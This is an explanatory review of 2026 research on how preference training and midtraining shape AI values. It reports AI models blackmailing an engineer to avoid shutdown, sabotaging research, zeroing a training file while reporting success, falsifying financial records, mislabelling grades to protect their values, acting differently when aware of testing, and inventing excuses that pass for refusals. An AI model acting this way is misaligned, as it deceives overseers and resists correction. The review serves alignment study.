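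The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which made Olmo, confirms the main points but words them more cautiously. It writes that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to particular pairs and tested changes meant to reduce it, whereas Goodfire's own page gives the impression that cleaning the data solved the problem. Ai2's account draws on Goodfire's experiments and interviews, so it isn't an independent replication, and Ai2 has a reason to advertise what open data make possible. Sun and colleagues provide better corroboration because they found the same loss of caution with a different test.

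### Why DPO changed Olmo more

These findings seem to conflict with *Value Drifts*, where DPO on standard preference data changed political stances only a little. Differences in measurement explain some of the conflict. *Value Drifts* counted refusals as neutral answers, whereas Sun and colleagues ranked 265 values, many of which depend on whether the model refuses. If DPO makes a model refuse slightly less often, dozens of values may change rank while its political stances hardly move. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered neutrality on every topic in *Value Drifts*, so both studies may have detected the same loss of reticence.

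The data also differed. Bhatia and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs, and in most of the relevant ones both answers took the same stance. Dolci is about four times as large, and its makers wanted the two answers to differ. Ettinger and colleagues report that a high contrast between the answers was critical for DPO to improve the model. They wanted contrast in quality, but the answers came from different models, and models also differ in how readily they refuse. If the models that wrote better answers also refused less, training on the pairs would have unintentionally rewarded compliance.

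Most of the pairs have little to do with values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a breakdown of a 150,000-pair version of Olmo 3's data, which includes about 42,000 pairs on following precise instructions, 27,000 on mathematics and 30,000 based on WildChat conversations. A general preference for answering over refusing could come from a minority of pairs if the others don't counteract it.

The models also differed in their earlier training. Olmo's SFT had just trained it to refuse harmful requests, so its refusal rate had room to fall. The models in *Value Drifts* had been trained on chat logs or simple instructions, with no separate safety data. Nobody has run both tests on the same model, so we don't know how much each difference matters. Testing Olmo's public checkpoints with the *Value Drifts* questions would be an easy first step.

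### Tracing a cause in one model family

Comparing checkpoints can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from the effects of the preference pairs and the starting SFT model. Tracing the change to particular pairs is inconclusive too, because some pair will always match a behaviour best, even if it had no effect, and Dolci also contains pairs that reward refusing. Stronger evidence requires changing the data and retraining.

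Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this for the older OLMo 2 7B. The SFT model refused certain harmful requests, but the DPO model complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the two models' answers to 150 such requests. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers matched this average, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with altered data.

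| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the pairs from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing about 8% of the pairs prevented well over half of the harmful answers on 120 prompts from real conversations. It did not lower scores for mathematics or following instructions. This is good evidence that the pairs helped to cause the behaviour. The researchers take the larger effect of swapping as a sign that the labels were wrong, but swapped pairs also train the model to refuse, so a larger effect was likely whether or not the labels were wrong. The result for the four source models supports the idea that a model's refusal habits can enter a dataset along with its answers.

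Dolci also weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect isn't specific to Olmo's pretraining. But that run still used Olmo 3's SFT data, and the effect could be smaller in a model with different SFT. All of these experiments also used DPO. Training the same SFT checkpoint on Dolci's chosen answers alone would show whether refusals weaken without it.

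## What laboratories report about training that carries over to new situations

Most evidence on whether chat training carries over to tool use comes from the companies that build the largest models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where chat training didn't carry over. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which a model worked as an agent, using tools and reading a fictional company's email. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which researchers call agentic misalignment.

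Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation, in which the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction often does. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The safety training thus seems to have changed how the model behaves as Claude more than how it predicts an AI will behave.

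### Training on the test's own scenarios

Anthropic's researchers first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. They used three "honeypots", situations that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The table shows the rate after SFT on different datasets.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned |
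|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, temptation declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewriting step | not stated | 19% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 transcripts, and in every one the assistant declined a temptation much like those in the test. Training on them lowered the log-odds of misbehaviour by only about 0.5 nats, perhaps partly because Claude had written the transcripts and already declined most of the time, so they contained little it wouldn't have produced anyway.

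To get better answers, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while Claude was writing, then removed it before training. The most effective instruction told Claude to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. With this instruction, Claude declined the same temptations but devoted more of each answer to ethical obligations. Training on these answers lowered the log-odds by about 2.2 nats. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples wasn't the cause.

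Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. By "reasons" they mean explanations in the visible answer, since these datasets contained no hidden reasoning. But the instruction also specified values such as transparency and deference to humans, so the two sets of answers probably differed in more than how full their explanations were.

Training on the test's own scenarios can also hide a problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of high-stakes situations involving tools, and training on blackmail scenarios lowers this to 1% in those scenarios but only to 18% elsewhere. The test now shows 1%, so the developer has lost the main warning of misbehaviour in the other situations. Similarly, Anthropic found that training on test-like scenarios improved the honeypot results without reducing misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment.

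Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have done well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated.

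### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on a larger share of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the time that approval takes. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

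A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment. None of the training conversations required the model to use tools, so the change carried over from chat to tool use.

Claude generated the dataset from sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It drafted a scenario and a user message, improved the message, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant section more closely. Without the step that improved user messages, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than no training. Training the model on advice to users therefore did little unless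 the advice was very good.

The advice was also more similar to the test than its format suggests. The researchers began the pipeline by telling Claude they were worried about a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that failure. The experiment shows that a principle can carry over from advice to action, but it does not show that advice about unrelated ethical questions would have worked as well.

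*Teaching Claude Why* doesn't test DPO, but its pipeline would supply suitable preference pairs, because each draft and its rewrite answer the same prompt and differ in the way that mattered. Training on these pairs with DPO would show whether it can teach what SFT taught here.

The closest comparison of SFT and DPO is in Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. SFT on single-turn advice improved the model on four unfamiliar tests, including two that involved tools and one in which the model played a therapist whose client described increasingly severe delusions. The researchers then replaced SFT with DPO, using answers written without the desired trait as the rejected ones. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the chosen ones likelier. A bounded variant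 designed to limit this sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, and the researchers decided it wasn't worth using.

They also found that training on chat data can make a model look safer with tools than it is. Their generated conversations contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. Such a model may invent an excuse for not acting, which can look like a principled refusal in a safety test. Mixing in the usual SFT data helped. The generated data could also teach unwanted habits. One model trained on examples of asking for clarification, each reasonable by itself, learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

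### Documents and stories

Anthropic also tried to change how the model predicts AIs in general will behave, using synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains on generated articles and stories in the style of pretraining text instead of on chat answers. The researchers trained a base model on the documents, then gave it a small amount of generic chat training. Just 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

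A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the earlier 22% because it covers only the blackmail scenario and comes from models that had received little safety training. In a related series of runs, the rate was still falling at about 350 million tokens.

They also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas the chats may partly teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. Even so, they answered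 differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap.

The benefit of the documents survived further training with reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly easy test. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming might have weakened the effect.

A simpler change was to add tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing chat environments, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. The post's introduction says this "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but its results section makes a weaker claim, describing a "small but significant" increase in how quickly the model improved.

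### The same examples, different values

Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier training on documents can determine which of these values a model learns. They trained a model on documents that discuss its specification, a text describing how it should behave and why, then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

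In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then gave both copies the same SFT on the cheese data. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed weaker effects.

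The SFT loss contains no information about why an answer is right, so values that predict the examples equally well have the same loss. The starting model determines which of these values training strengthens, and the documents changed that model.

A second experiment tested an email agent that finds out it may be replaced. The fine-tuning data consisted of single-turn conversations. The table shows misalignment rates averaged over four training seeds. In the comparison method, supervised fine-tuning also included the model's written reasoning about the specification.

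| Model | Untrained | SFT with written reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on the documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed. After 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B reached the same result with about 40 times fewer examples. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and about 10 times fewer with it. These estimates come from a single seed. With enough examples, SFT with written reasoning did as well on Qwen3-32B without the documents, and misalignment fell close to zero either way.

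The specification in this experiment dealt directly with the failure that the test measures. It discussed the fear of being shut down and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about it. A specification about honesty or fairness might have helped much less. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that for the agentic tests they had trained models that were already instruction-tuned. The documents usually come first, before the model has learned that it is an assistant.

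Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a specification. They started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules, keeping the total length the same. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. This is better evidence that explanations help than Anthropic's honeypot comparison is, because the researchers matched the amount of training data.

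### Why OpenAI found no effect on agents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, and a second copy on another 230,000 in which AIs behave badly. Both sets of documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*. A third copy had neither set. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

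On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored similarly, and both scored at least as high as the third copy. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored higher than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behaved. On agentic tests, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. Except on the multiple-choice questions, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

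Several differences in design could explain why Anthropic's researchers saw large effects.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution, and stories | A specification about self-preservation | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly |
| Chat training afterwards | Generic, with some safety data | Conversations that follow the specification | Reasoning tasks only |
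| Reinforcement learning | Harmless behaviour | None reported | Mathematics, programming and reasoning |
| Agentic tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing | Leaks and endangering people | Secret rule-breaking, cheating on coding tasks |
| Effect on agents | Large | Large | None on average |

The amount of text is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens per copy, roughly eight times as many as Li and colleagues used in their data-saving runs. The documents also gave reasons, explaining why the AI had avoided the alternative.

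The training that followed is a better explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, neither the documents alone nor the example conversations alone came close to the combined result. OpenAI deliberately trained its copies without example conversations about safety, to isolate the effect of the documents. Its result therefore shows what documents do by themselves before reasoning training, not whether they make safety training work better.

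The two companies' agentic tests also differ. OpenAI ran a version of the blackmail scenario but counted it as a chat test, and the copy trained on good AIs did best on it. The two companies' results therefore agree in direction on their most similar scenario. Some of OpenAI's agentic tests measure reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a reward, for instance by cheating on unit tests. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their methods prevent a model from learning to do this.

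### How later training can override the documents

Outside researchers have since tested the method under harder conditions. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described AIs that maximise profit. The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous because the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice.

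When the two motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter. This supports the cheese result at a much larger scale. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured profit over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In chat, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

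They also tested rules that were in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on documents about the charter raised how often GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules from 19% to 53%, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing an AI following them. In another Gemma model, the documents' effect fell from 34% to 8% when reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced SFT. Most of these results come from single runs in one artificial setting, but they fit OpenAI's finding that later training can matter more than the documents.

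*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether training a model on documents can prevent emergent misalignment. Llama-3.3-70B was trained on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws, and reinforcement learning then taught it to hack programming tasks. The model described hacking favourably, even when challenged, but still became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour.

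Jose and Stastny were able to use documents to link reward hacking to unrelated ethical views. They conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than replace an existing one. The cheese experiment fits this conclusion, since the model had no strong prior reason for its preferences. Anthropic's stories fit it less well, because they reduced blackmail even though they conflicted with the model's existing expectations about AIs.

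### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI had a more positive result from changing the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations, each designed to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 subjects, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for grading the answer. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

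The trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests outside its training data. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also improved on a test of deception in tool use, which the training had not covered.

A second model received only health conversations in its 5%. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that are impossible without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The researchers were looking for a beneficial counterpart to emergent misalignment, and this is their best evidence for one.

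A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests checked, which showed that the conversations alone weren't responsible for the improvement. This resembles Anthropic's finding that advice had little effect without the final rewrite. In both experiments, a suitable prompt helped only when the training signal favoured a particularly good answer.

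Training also raised the model's refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where many requests call for caution, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so the extra refusals don't explain the improvement. It improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real user conversations, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, so gains in real use may be smaller than the overall average suggests.

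The beneficial traits also seemed to withstand later harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model's behaviour harder to change.

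The study does not include SFT or DPO runs on the same conversations, so although it shows that a small share of training can have broad benefits, it does not show that reinforcement learning is necessary for them.

### What still goes wrong

A model with a low blackmail rate may still misbehave in other ways when it uses tools. Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models available in summer 2026, using simulated workplaces in which another model played the people. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

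In one scenario, each model worked on an AI research project that it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them, for instance by replacing a file with zeros and reporting success. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered in five runs but always told the team. In another scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop, which its developer's rules also forbid.

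One failure of training on values occurred when Claude models graded other models. The grader read transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, it was wrong 3.3% of the time. Its written reasoning often mentioned the consequences for training. When it was explicitly allowed to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

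Here the model gave a false answer to protect behaviour that its training had encouraged. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to object or decline in such cases rather than deceive. Teaching a model to care about a value evidently doesn't ensure that it will pursue that value only by acceptable means. Whether training on ethical reasons makes this failure more or less likely is unknown, because Lynch and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training.

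The failure rates can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers looked for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models. They also chose the grading transcripts from cases that Claude models tend to consider morally important. Other models may have similar weaknesses on subjects that nobody searched.

### What outsiders can check

The company reports leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge them. Anthropic has not released the weights of its experimental models or the full training mixture. *Teaching Claude Why* gives misalignment rates without matching figures for general ability or needless refusals, which a developer would want to see before adopting the method. Anthropic changed many other parts of its training between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement in its released models can't be credited to the advice data or the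 documents alone.

A reader also can't tell how many attempts failed before the reported ones succeeded. Google DeepMind's researchers are unusual in reporting that they spent many weeks training on documents without a positive result and often damaged the model's abilities. In the end, the documents improved the model's results on most of their tests.

Anthropic published the steps and several of the prompts it used to generate its data, so others can build a similar dataset, as Google DeepMind did. OpenAI has made its midtraining documents public, but not its model or post-training pipeline. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits would be harder to repeat because it relied on the company's own reinforcement learning mixture and partly on private tests.

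*Model Spec Midtraining* is the easiest of these studies to repeat, because it used open models and its code is public. Baines and colleagues include a reproduction of it in their appendices. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reused its method of generating fine-tuning conversations to train four open models on single values from Anthropic's constitution. They also trained the models with DPO on existing preference data. SFT and DPO both consistently moved models towards the target value. The researchers could generate SFT examples for all 66 values, but public datasets contained enough suitable preference pairs for only 49.
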